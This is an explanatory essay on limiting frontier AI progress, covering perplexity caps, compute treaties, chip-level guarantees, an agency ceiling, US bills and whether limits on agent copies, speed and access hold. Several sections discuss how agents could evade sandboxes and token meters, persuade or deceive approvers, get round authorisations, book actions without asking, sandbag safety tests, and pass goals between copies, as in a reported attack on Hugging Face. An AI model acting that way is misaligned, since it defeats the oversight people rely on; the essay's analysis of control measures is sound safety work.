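Suppose a text has four tokens, and a model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The model's perplexity on this text is the fourth root of 2 × 4 × 8 × 4, which is 4. On average, it was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1, so lower is better. A limit would forbid companies from training models with a perplexity below a certain value. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called pretraining loss.

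Pachocki chose this measure because developers get most of a model's intelligence from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict a huge amount of text. OpenAI published the scores of 13 models on code of its own that it had kept out of their training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would help competitors, so OpenAI accepted a small competitive disadvantage by publishing them.

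The slow decline before 2026 also shows a weakness of the measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although they were almost three years apart. GPT-5.2 was far more capable, but most of the improvement came from later stages of training.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and receives rewards for doing them well.

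Faisal reports the comparison Kaplan made with OpenAI's models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Lorica (2026) explains in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that a limit on pretraining would also encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which brings its own safety problems.

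Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found that open-weight models with the same perplexity became more capable about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. A limit might therefore halve the speed of progress at most. Ivanov doubts that the result applies directly to the leading companies, which would put more effort into the later stages of training if a limit blocked the first stage.

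Companies could also make a model look worse at prediction than it is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns a probability of zero to any token containing that letter, so its perplexity on ordinary English is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot this trick easily. To catch subtler tricks, auditors would have to read the company's training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out hidden abilities.

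Larsen and colleagues also warn that researchers would keep finding better training methods while the limit was in force. If the limit ended, or one company broke it, the unused methods could produce a sudden jump in AI ability. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance. They argue that even a temporary delay gives people more time, and that companies could improve a poor rule later. This seems right as long as nobody treats the limit as sufficient on its own.

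Kaplan would rather combine a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would check the figures. This combination covers more of what people worry about than a single number would, but it also gives the companies more to argue over.

All these measures concern the quality of a model's thought or the effects of using it. A perplexity limit does not restrict how many copies of a model a company runs or how fast they work. It could even increase the number of copies, because chips that a company may not use to train a better model can run more copies of the one it has. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a rule that would affect copies more directly. After training a model that advances the frontier, a company would not use any copies of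 it for AI research for a set number of days.

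## Limits set by law, treaty and chip design

A law or treaty can hold companies to limits that competition would otherwise push them to drop. Governments could cap training compute, which limits how capable new models become, or inference compute, which limits how many copies run and how fast. Most proposals would cap training compute.

A cap on the compute used to develop models can increase the number of agents a company runs. Suppose a company has 1 million H100 equivalents and uses half of them to develop new models, and a government then allows only 300,000 for that purpose. The next model will probably come later or be less capable, but the company can use the other 200,000 to run agents. Epoch AI's figures for GPT-5 imply about nine copies per H100 equivalent at 50 tokens a second. At that rate, the company could run 1.8 million more copies. A cap on inference alone would limit the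 number of copies, but the company could still develop a much better model and run copies of that.

### A treaty that caps training

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks whether governments that decided to restrain AI development would still be able to do so. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, and starts from a draft international agreement published in 2025. Its main steps are:

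1. Governments agree on a maximum amount of training compute and prohibit any training run above it.
2. They locate the AI chips in their territory and move every cluster above a certain size into monitored data centres.
3. Monitoring equipment there checks that nobody uses the chips for a prohibited run or tampers with the equipment.
4. Governments track new chips from the factory, so that only monitored data centres receive them.
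5. They restrict research that would undermine the threshold, such as work on more efficient training.
6. Countries inspect one another's compliance.

A large training run is fairly hard to hide. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take 10,000 H100 chips about 290 days if they achieved a fifth of their theoretical maximum speed on 8-bit numbers. Inspectors also have relatively few places to watch, because a small number of factories make nearly all advanced chips and large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power.

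Companies could still run existing models, which would keep the treaty's economic cost down. The same 10,000 H100 equivalents could run about 90,000 copies of a model like GPT-5 at 50 tokens a second. The treaty would not limit how many copies a company ran, how fast they worked or what data they could read, although the research restrictions would presumably apply to agents' work too.

### When small clusters matter

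This arrangement works only while no existing model is too dangerous to run. Barnett calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it can directly cause catastrophic harm or substantially help people develop another model that can, or if somebody could modify it to do either. Once such a model existed, governments would have to control inference as well, and small clusters would become a problem.

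Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the largest open-weight models take up about 1 terabyte, which fits in the memory of 13 H100s. At nine copies per chip, those 13 H100s could run about 120 copies. Someone could split 10,000 chips into more than 750 such groups in different buildings and still run about 90,000 copies in total.

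Barnett describes two ways to monitor inference. Inspectors could look for prohibited work, such as designing biological weapons or doing AI research, or they could confirm that chips run only approved models. Either method could in principle support a cap on copies, because inspectors would already be checking what each chip was doing. But they would have to check even the smallest clusters that could run the model, and Barnett thinks this may be prohibitively difficult.

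Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because training leaves copies of the weights on many chips, along with saved versions from earlier stages, and a developer could secretly keep one. Nobody yet knows how to prove to a rival country that every copy is gone. Barnett therefore argues that it would be far easier never to train such a model.

The weakest part of the plan may be its assumption that existing models can't substantially help develop a dangerous successor. Claude already writes most of the code that Anthropic adds to its main codebase, and agents there have run a research project largely on their own. If this counts as substantial help, governments would have to monitor inference from the first day. Barnett acknowledges that nobody knows how to measure whether a model can give that much help.

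### How governments could lose the option

Barnett lists 15 developments that could make restraint more difficult or impossible. Four are reversible, such as governments refusing inspections, and six would be difficult to reverse. The other five are almost impossible to undo. They include the development or release of a dangerous model and continued progress in training efficiency.

Estimates of that progress vary enormously. Barnett cites studies in which the training compute needed for a given level of ability fell by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. If a model takes 10,000 H100s and 290 days to train today, an equally capable one would need the following number of chips for the same length of time:

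| Years from now | If the compute needed falls 3-fold a year | If it falls 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 3,300 | 170 |
| 2 | 1,100 | 3 |
| 3 | 370 | less than 1 |

The fastest rate is unlikely to last for three years, especially if governments restrict the research behind it. But even at the slowest rate, a medium-sized company could soon afford enough chips. Governments would have to keep lowering both the threshold and the maximum size of the clusters they leave unmonitored.

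Restricting research is difficult too. Barnett suggests tracking the fairly small number of people who can advance the field and interviewing them regularly about their work. Such monitoring would achieve much less if agents could do the research, because a company could start thousands of new copies of an agent on chips it was allowed to use. A training cap would then depend on some control over inference.

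Chips may also spread too widely to track. Smugglers leave few records, and a government that expects a ban might stockpile chips or refuse to open its military data centres. Developers are learning to split one training run across many distant sites. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or ask internet providers to look for suspicious transfers, but a skilled operator might evade both.

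If countries did not trust the monitoring equipment, they could switch off their AI chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. That would stop every copy running on those chips, including useful ones. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. This suggests that rivals might accept inspections of AI chips too, but it is weaker evidence that inspectors would find what they were looking for, because weights are much easier to copy and hide than missiles.

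The political obstacles may also grow. People and businesses that depend on AI will have more to lose from restrictions, and AI companies will have more money to spend on opposing them.

Barnett recommends several measures that would not restrict AI development now. Governments could require new chips to report their location, discourage direct sales to small buyers in favour of renting computing power from large data centres, and place permanent inspectors inside AI companies. They could also control exports of chip-making equipment and exchange information with rivals. Governments may lose the option to restrict development without warning, so Barnett would rather act too early than too late. That argument would support acting early at almost any time, so the benefits of each measure still have to outweigh its drawbacks. Chip tracking seems a useful precaution with fairly small drawbacks.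 Steering small buyers towards renting, however, would give a handful of cloud companies more control over who can run AI.

### Chips that report how people use them

Inspections would be easier to accept if a country could prove its compliance with an agreement without revealing its models. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building this ability into the hardware. Each AI chip, or small group of chips, would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second chip called a guarantee processor. All data and instructions going to or from the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could encrypt them and sign statements about them with a secret key.

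Suppose two countries agree to train no model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The guarantee processors in a data centre would each record the operations that their own AI chips contributed to a training run. They would exchange signed totals, add them up and sign a single statement that the run had stayed under the limit. The other country could check the signature without learning the exact total, the training data or the model's design.

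The owner or a group of governments could also set rules that the guarantee processor enforces:

| Subject | What the device could prove | What it could block |
|---|---|---|
| Location | That a chip is roughly where its owner says | Operation outside an approved area |
| Training | That a run stayed below a limit | Training beyond the limit, or without a licence |
| Ability | A model's score on an automatic test | Further training after a model exceeds a set score |
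| Weights | That a model runs with certain safeguards | Moving the weights to an unapproved device |

The rule about weights is the most useful for limiting copies. If a developer allowed a model to run only on 1,000 approved H100s, those chips could run about 9,000 copies at 50 tokens a second, wherever they were. Petrie and colleagues see this control over widely deployed models as an advantage over other ways of governing computing power. The rule would work only for models trained on such devices, and only if the weights never leaked.

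Much of this did not exist when Petrie and colleagues published the proposal in April 2025. Some chips could already encrypt their work and prove how they were configured, but Nvidia's version did not yet support jobs running on several chips at once. Engineers still had to develop an enclosure that could withstand a government's attempts to open it, an open-source guarantee processor, and reliable ways to check work spread over thousands of chips. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version was feasible but thought it could take several years. More than a year later, Barnett wrote that tools for telling training from inference still had to advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations.

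### Privacy, tampering and power

A company might reasonably worry about a device that can monitor everything its chips do. Petrie and colleagues propose making the device's design public, so that anyone can inspect it, and letting only general statements leave the enclosure. This protects privacy well for checks on how many operations a run used. Privacy is harder to protect when checking whether a developer trained a model to do badly on a safety test, because the check may require details that the developer wants to keep private.

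Tampering is a more serious problem, because the country under inspection has the chips in its own buildings and can spend years studying them. If the enclosure detected an intrusion, it would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the AI chip. The chips would also stop working without regular software updates, for example every three months. Petrie and colleagues still expect flaws in early versions, which they would combine with physical inspections, intelligence work and rewards for whistleblowers. The enclosures would not help against a country that could manufacture chips without them.

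The hardware also cannot detect some distinctions. If an agent searches a program for security flaws, the computation looks much the same whether somebody wants to repair the flaws or exploit them. A guarantee processor could limit how many copies do such work, but it could not detect which of them were working for an attacker.

Whoever sets the rules for this system could disable much of the world's AI hardware, and Petrie and colleagues acknowledge a significant potential for abuse. They suggest requiring several major states to approve each rule, or building devices that can verify claims but cannot enforce anything. Requiring approval from several states would make it harder for one government to use the system against another, but it would do less to protect companies, citizens and smaller countries if the major powers agreed with each other.

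Whether governments would stay in such an agreement depends on what they expect from leaving it. In a simple model, Petrie and colleagues found that an agreement is stable under three conditions. Breaking it must give a country at most a 75% chance of winning the race for dominance. Participants must see at least a 10% risk of catastrophe without coordination, and they must not consider victory more than about 1.5 times as good as the existing balance of power. If defeat and catastrophe both count as zero, and the balance of power counts as 1, the value of breaking the agreement at those limits is:

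0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01

This is almost the same as the value of keeping the agreement. A government that valued victory twice as much would get 1.35 and have a clear reason to leave. Fast detection reduces a violator's chance of winning, so even imperfect devices could make an agreement more stable if they exposed violations early.

### A legal ceiling on agency

A law could limit how independently each agent behaves instead of limiting the hardware. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose measuring agency separately from intelligence. They divide agency into how rigidly a system keeps its preferences from task to task, how far it proceeds without asking people, and how persistently it pursues a goal after setbacks.

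Suppose an agent is asked to book a flight for under $300, but every seat costs more. An agent with little persistence reports the problem and stops, while a more persistent one tries other dates and airports. If the persistent agent also has a lot of independence, it may book a flight to a different city without asking the traveller, because that seems close enough.

Boddy and Joseph would measure these traits inside the model instead of relying on what it writes. Researchers would first record the model's internal activity during tasks that show more or less of a trait. They would then train a probe, a simple statistical tool, to recognise the pattern. Another probe would supply a direction in which to push the activity:

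new activity = old activity + α × v

Here v is the direction linked to the trait and α is the strength of the push. A controller would adjust α until the measured trait reached a chosen level between −1 and 1. Regulators could require tests before release, set different limits for different industries and ban systems above a certain level. Insurers could charge more for agents with more agency.

Nobody has yet shown that this works for agency, and Boddy and Joseph say it needs testing across many kinds of agent. The method they build on changed a chatbot's internal representation of its user's age, gender, education and social status. Persistence over hundreds of steps is probably harder to isolate than these traits, and reducing it could make an agent worse at legitimate work. With an open-weight model, users could also change the setting back.

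A ceiling for each agent would also miss group behaviour. In the attack on Hugging Face, new agents took over the work of agents whose runs had ended, so the group was more persistent than any of its members. A thousand copies could each stay within a legal limit on persistence and still pursue a goal for weeks by passing it from one to another. A ceiling on agency would therefore work better with limits on the number of copies and on what they can tell one another.

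### Three proposals in the US Congress

As of early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced models, but none had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and allow the government to block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
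|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Form | Revised bill | Bill | Discussion draft |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Blocking a model | Government can block dangerous models | No release without approval | Commerce Secretary can block release |
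| Pace of capability growth | No direct limit | No direct limit | Regulator can set limits |

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office gives the most detailed account of the FRONTIER Act's blocking power, but it covers an earlier version, from July. Under that version, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90. The Secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding of danger. Breaking an order could cost a developer $10 million per violation per day.

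The power to restrict a model, as well as suspend it, could be used to limit copies. The Secretary could presumably let a company keep running a model on a limited number of machines, or without internet access, while engineers fixed a problem. But this would be an emergency measure for one model, and a company that posed no imminent danger could run as many copies as it liked.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the July version left decisions about releasing dangerous models to their developers. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists that version as pending in a House committee. Hashim and colleagues describe the revised bill as the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

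The MONITOR Act, which Schiff announced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This would control when customers get access, but it would matter less for the copies a company runs for its own research, where the danger of agents improving their successors is greatest.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to limiting the pace of AI progress. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what companies put into developing frontier models. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

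CAISI might use the same powers to limit copies and speed. If agents do much of the research, their tokens are an input to development, and CAISI could cap them. A requirement for human oversight could have a similar effect. If people had to read 1% of what research agents wrote, a company whose reviewers were fully occupied would have to hire more reviewers or slow down all its agents in order to add more. But the draft only gives CAISI the power to make rules, so any limits would depend on how CAISI used that power.

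Hashim and colleagues consider timing the draft's biggest weakness. The power to issue emergency orders would begin almost immediately, but it is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", as Jacobs put it in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Most other measures would take 18 months. In that time, the training compute needed for a given ability would fall about fivefold at the slowest rate of progress that Barnett cites.

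The proposals would leave stronger state laws in place, but a separate Senate draft would override state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the draft combined this provision with a power to block models.

### Rules that already apply

The federal government has acted without waiting for these bills. In mid-2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models, Roll Call reported. Hashim and colleagues suggest that the administration's approach already resembles licensing in practice. They report that a White House group called the SI Force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

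According to the office of Rep. Lieu, the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities. Lieu's bill, introduced in July, would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. A shutdown reduces the number of copies on a developer's machines to zero, but it is of little use for reducing them to a number that people consider safe to keep running.

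State laws mostly require disclosure. When California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act were still bills, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described them as requiring large developers to publish their safety and security plans. Both are now law, and neither sets a maximum number of copies, a maximum speed or a general limit on the data agents may read. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on regulating frontier AI that centres on adopting and publishing such plans. A company could include a limit on copies in its plan, but it would choose the number itself.

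The definitions in these laws are also poorly suited to harm spread across many copies of an agent. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, both states count harm as a catastrophic risk only if it comes from a single incident. The July version of the FRONTIER Act had the same condition, with a threshold of $1 billion for property damage. If 10,000 copies each caused $200,000 of damage to a different business, the total would be $2 billion, but lawyers could argue about whether that was one incident or 10,000. The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft, leaves out the single-incident condition.

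Other bills would help the government gather information that a cap would need. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how much AI research is done by AI systems themselves, according to Rep. Whitesides's office. A 2025 Senate bill posted on congress.wiki would require a plan with proposals for continuous, automatic monitoring of AI hardware.

Of the proposed limits, California's Keeping Human Control of AI Act deals most directly with the split between training and inference. State senator Josh Becker introduced the bill on 7 December 2026, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Large developers would have to publish monthly reports on how they divided their computing power between reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers, and independent auditors would check the figures. The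 bill would also cap the compute that companies use to build more capable systems. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that the Great American AI Act could conflict with some of California's new proposals, because it would override state laws on AI model development for three years.

Such a cap would have to account for agents that do research. Running them is technically inference, but their work helps build the next model. If the cap counted only training runs, a company could move chips from training to research agents and stay within the law. If it also counted the agents' computing power, it would limit how many copies could do research. Auditors would then have to know what each copy was working on, since the same model can answer a customer's question one minute and design an experiment the next.

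## Whether the limits hold as agents become more capable

Limits on copies, speed and information are easiest to rely on when the people who set them understand the work at least as well as the agents do. There are good reasons to expect the limits to weaken once the agents understand it better. The limits do not restrict how well each copy thinks, software and people have to enforce them, and the most useful agents tend to need the most access. The main reason to expect the limits to hold is that an agent still needs time, tools and permission to act on its thoughts.

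### One slow copy that thinks better

Caps on copies and speed limit how many attempts agents make and how soon they finish, but not the quality of their thinking, which Bostrom treated as a separate form of superintelligence. On the ten-step problem that Epoch AI described, six tries by the better model were worth about 700 by the weaker one, and the gap widens as plans get longer. With 20 steps, a single try by the better model would be worth about 12,000 by the weaker one, so a cap that stops the weaker model may not stop the better one.

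A fixed token budget also restricts agents less as models improve. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on a simulated company network where a complete attack takes 32 steps. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o from August 2024 completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 completed 9.8, almost six times as many. By comparison, raising the budget tenfold improved results by at most 59%. The improvement across models was uneven, and on a simulated industrial control system the most recent models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of seven steps.

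The most famous example of better thinking in 2026 is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found with Claude and released on 20 November. The hypothesis concerns how often prime numbers occur and had been open since 1859. Alpöge brought together two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, but he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). His timeline of the main advances covers about six weeks. If Claude had worked at a tenth of the speed, the proof might have arrived about a year later, a short delay after 167 years.

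Slowing agents is also supposed to give people time to read what the agents write. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. At 300 words a page and 238 words a minute, which is faster than anyone reads advanced mathematics, one person would need two and a half years of full-time work to read them.

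People nonetheless confirmed the proof within a day. Alpöge had written it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that dozens of people compiled the 17 million lines of code, compared the result with the accepted statement of the hypothesis and ran several independent proof checkers. They did not need to understand the argument, because mathematicians had already written down exactly what it had to prove.

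People can check the work of a more capable agent if they can specify the result precisely enough, but few jobs allow this. For example, nobody can formally specify what makes a hospital's staff rota fair, or everything a software owner would object to in an update. A reviewer of such work has to understand what the agent has done, and extra time helps only if the reviewer is capable of understanding it.

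### The software and people that enforce the limits

Sandboxes and the meters that count an agent's tokens are programs, so an agent that is better at finding flaws than the engineers who wrote them may be able to get around them. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help but with their safeguards off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

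A security team might have noticed the intrusion and stopped it, so the result is better evidence of how unattended software holds up than of how a defended company would. Tests on real systems were harder for the models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

An agent may also be able to persuade people to lift a limit. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, in short text conversations with members of the public about British policy questions. The models shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did. When 43 of the debaters returned after about eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI that had beaten them, the models still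 led by 4.1 points.

The researchers then slowed the AI to the pace of a human writer. It normally replied in less than a second with an average of 294 words. Under the limit, it took about 92 seconds and wrote about 55 words, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims was closely correlated with persuasiveness.

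This is unusually direct evidence that a speed limit can restrain an ability in which AI is ahead of people. A company could apply such a limit by making agents submit short requests for approval at a human pace. But an agent held to that pace was still as persuasive as a coached champion, and an experiment on today's models cannot rule out that a future model might choose its 55 words better.

The conversations also differed from an approval process. The participants had volunteered for a survey and had little at stake, while someone who approves an agent's actions has rules to follow and could lose their job. Still, the participants were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both were about equally persuasive. This seems likely to be true of approvers too, so they should check the facts in a request against another source instead of trusting their impression of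 whether the agent is honest.

### Useful work and access

Timothy Lee found in Understanding AI that a coding agent "becomes more useful with a longer leash", and acknowledged that it could then do more harm if it malfunctioned. Both the benefit and the potential harm of loosening the limits grow as agents improve. Suppose an agent advises a hospital group on its drug orders, and staff can carry out 50 recommendations a day. If the agent produces 50 good recommendations a day, the hospitals lose little by keeping it out of the ordering system. If a better agent produces 500, nine-tenths of them go unused, and managers have a strong reason to let it place the orders itself, though it could also do more damage with that access than the weaker agent could.

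Some very valuable work needs hardly any access. A copy of an agent can prove a theorem in a sealed sandbox with a library of known results. A company could keep its most capable agents on such work and give the logins for its systems to less capable ones. But it would then have to watch what the capable agents told the others to do, and it would give up the profits from letting its most capable agents run its operations.

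### Luuk's split of impact into three parts

Hendrik Luuk, who works at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, expects restrictions on access and knowledge to keep working at any level of ability. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, divides an agent's effect on the world as follows:

impact = (I × K × C) + (K × C) + C

I stands for intelligence, which here means how well an agent chooses ideas worth testing. K is its relevant knowledge, and C is its control, meaning the actions its permissions and tools let it take. Each runs from 0 to 1. The first term covers new discoveries, the second covers following known instructions, and the third covers what an agent can do through authority alone.

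Knowledge matters as well as intelligence. Archimedes was probably as gifted as Einstein, but he could not have discovered relativity because he lacked algebraic notation, centuries of astronomical observations and the experiments on light that prompted the theory. Control matters even without much intelligence or knowledge, since a ruler of ordinary ability who inherits an autocratic state can do enormous harm.

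Suppose an agent has K = 0.5 and control C = 0.2. Doubling its intelligence from 0.5 to 1 raises its impact only from 0.35 to 0.40. Halving its control to 0.1 then cuts the impact to 0.20.

Luuk calls the formula an accounting device, not a calibrated law. This caution is necessary because the conclusion is largely built into the formula. Control (C) appears in every term, so halving it always halves the impact, while raising intelligence from zero to the maximum can never add more than half. The formula also leaves out what worries people most, that an agent could use its intelligence to gain control.

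Luuk separately describes a catastrophe that happens within days or weeks as a chain of events. A superintelligent agent must already have the knowledge it needs or acquire it quickly, then quickly turn that knowledge into control over something dangerous, and then misuse it. People can prevent this fast catastrophe by breaking any link, and Luuk thinks the step from knowledge to control is the best place to try.

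### How much faster intelligence makes an agent

The model also includes an estimate of how much time intelligence saves. An agent faces a list of options, of which a share r work. With probability a it picks the best option, and otherwise it picks at random, so its chance of picking one that works is a + (1 − a)r. A less intelligent agent picks the best option with probability b. The more intelligent agent finds its next working option sooner by a factor of:

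M = (a + (1 − a)r) ÷ (b + (1 − b)r)

If the better agent picks the best option 90% of the time, the weaker one does so 10% of the time, and a tenth of the options work, then:

M = (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.91 ÷ 0.19 ≈ 4.8

When half of the options work, the advantage is only 1.7, because the weaker agent often succeeds by luck. When one option in 100 works, the advantage is 8.3. It can never exceed a ÷ b, which is 9 here, no matter how rare the working options become.

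That ceiling is reassuring only if the weaker agent is reasonably good. If the weaker agent picks the best option nine times in 1,000, the ceiling rises to 100, and at nine times in 10,000 it rises to 1,000. When people have almost no idea where to look, which is also when quality of thought counts most, b is close to zero and the ceiling is too high to matter.

### What the simulations found

Luuk tested these ideas in a simulated search for discoveries. The four main scenarios each had 100 real hypotheses and 900 worthless ones. An agent could test many of the real ones only after confirming others. The agents started with 10% of the real hypotheses already confirmed. A test took one unit of time in digital work and 100 units in physical work. In two of the scenarios, ten important hypotheses also needed authorisation, so testing them took 20 times as long in digital work and five times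 as long in physical work.

| Scenario | Time for the ordinary agent (b = 0.1) | Time for the superintelligent agent (a = 0.9) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 90 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
| Digital, with authorisations | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 times |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |
| Physical, with authorisations | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 times |

The authorisations shrank the superintelligent agent's advantage because it wasted so little time on dead ends that it spent most of its time waiting. Luuk concludes that authorisations slow highly intelligent agents disproportionately. This is true in relative terms, but in digital work they delayed the superintelligent agent less (41 units of time) than the ordinary agent (56 units).

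A smaller advantage does not necessarily give people enough time to respond. If a digital test takes a minute, the superintelligent agent finishes in about ten minutes without authorisations and 52 minutes with them. The added 41 minutes come from roughly two authorisations per run, each taking 20 minutes. If each took a day, the agent would need about two days, which is long enough for somebody to look at what it is doing.

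In physical work, testing sets a minimum time. Even an agent that always picked the best option needed 902 units, the equivalent of nine tests. If each test took a week, the result would have taken at least about two months, however well the agent reasoned. Luuk gives the real example of the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists predicted in 1964 but did not detect until 2012.

Luuk's paper supports the claim in its title more with practical arguments than with its simulations. In digital work, an ordinary agent without authorisations took 90 units and a superintelligent agent with them took 51.5, so limiting intelligence delayed the outcome more than requiring authorisations did. Luuk acknowledges that limiting intelligence causes substantial delays but gives practical reasons against relying on it. If an AI system improved very quickly, nobody could reduce its intelligence in time, and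 if it improved slowly, the other limits would work too. Making a system less intelligent would also make it less useful, which would leave room for somebody else to build a stronger one.

The evidence for limiting knowledge is even weaker. The superintelligent agent took 13.1 units in an easier digital scenario, where it started with 70% of the real hypotheses confirmed, but only 10.5 in a harder scenario, where it started with 10%. The scenarios differ in other ways, so this does not show that starting with less knowledge helps the agent. Luuk mentions a matched comparison in which agents with less initial knowledge took longer, but does not publish the figures.

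### If an agent can get round an authorisation

In the simulation, an authorisation only makes an agent wait. The simulated authorisations are weaker than real ones because nobody refuses a request, but stronger because no agent gets past one early. If the superintelligent agent could avoid half of the waiting in the digital scenario, its time would fall from 51.5 units to about 31, and its advantage over an ordinary agent that could not do the same would rise from 2.8 to 4.7. In practice, an agent that can get round one authorisation can probably get round others of the same kind, so it might avoid most of the waiting or very little of it.

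Luuk accepts that limits would ultimately be futile if every complex system had a flaw that led to full control and a superintelligent agent could always find it. Developers would then have to rely on shaping the agent's goals. But the agent would also need enough access to exploit the flaw and enough time to finish before anyone responded. Whether it would have both depends on how the particular system is built.

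This is why Luuk recommends independent approvals, such as requiring several people to agree or someone to turn a physical key. If an agent has a 20% chance of deceiving one approver, it has a 0.8% chance of deceiving three who investigate separately. If all three read the same misleading summary, the chance may stay close to 20%. Like waiting periods, these checks suit only a small number of dangerous actions.

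Agents can become more capable without becoming more inclined to break their limits. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. This is encouraging, but GPT-5.6 Sol is a low standard for comparison, since it was among the models running in the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. The comparison also measures how the models behave rather than what they could do.

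### If an agent can think of new options

In Luuk's simulation, intelligence only determines which hypotheses an agent tests first, so all the agents eventually reach about the same result and the better ones get there sooner. Real researchers also come up with ideas that were on nobody's list. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because a solution would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between fields (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). If the only option that works is missing from people's list, their chance of picking it is zero and the formula puts no upper limit on M.

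In Luuk's simulation, agents can unlock new hypotheses by confirming earlier ones, which is meant to represent an AI system improving itself. But the programmer fixed the full list of hypotheses before the search began, so no agent could add to it.

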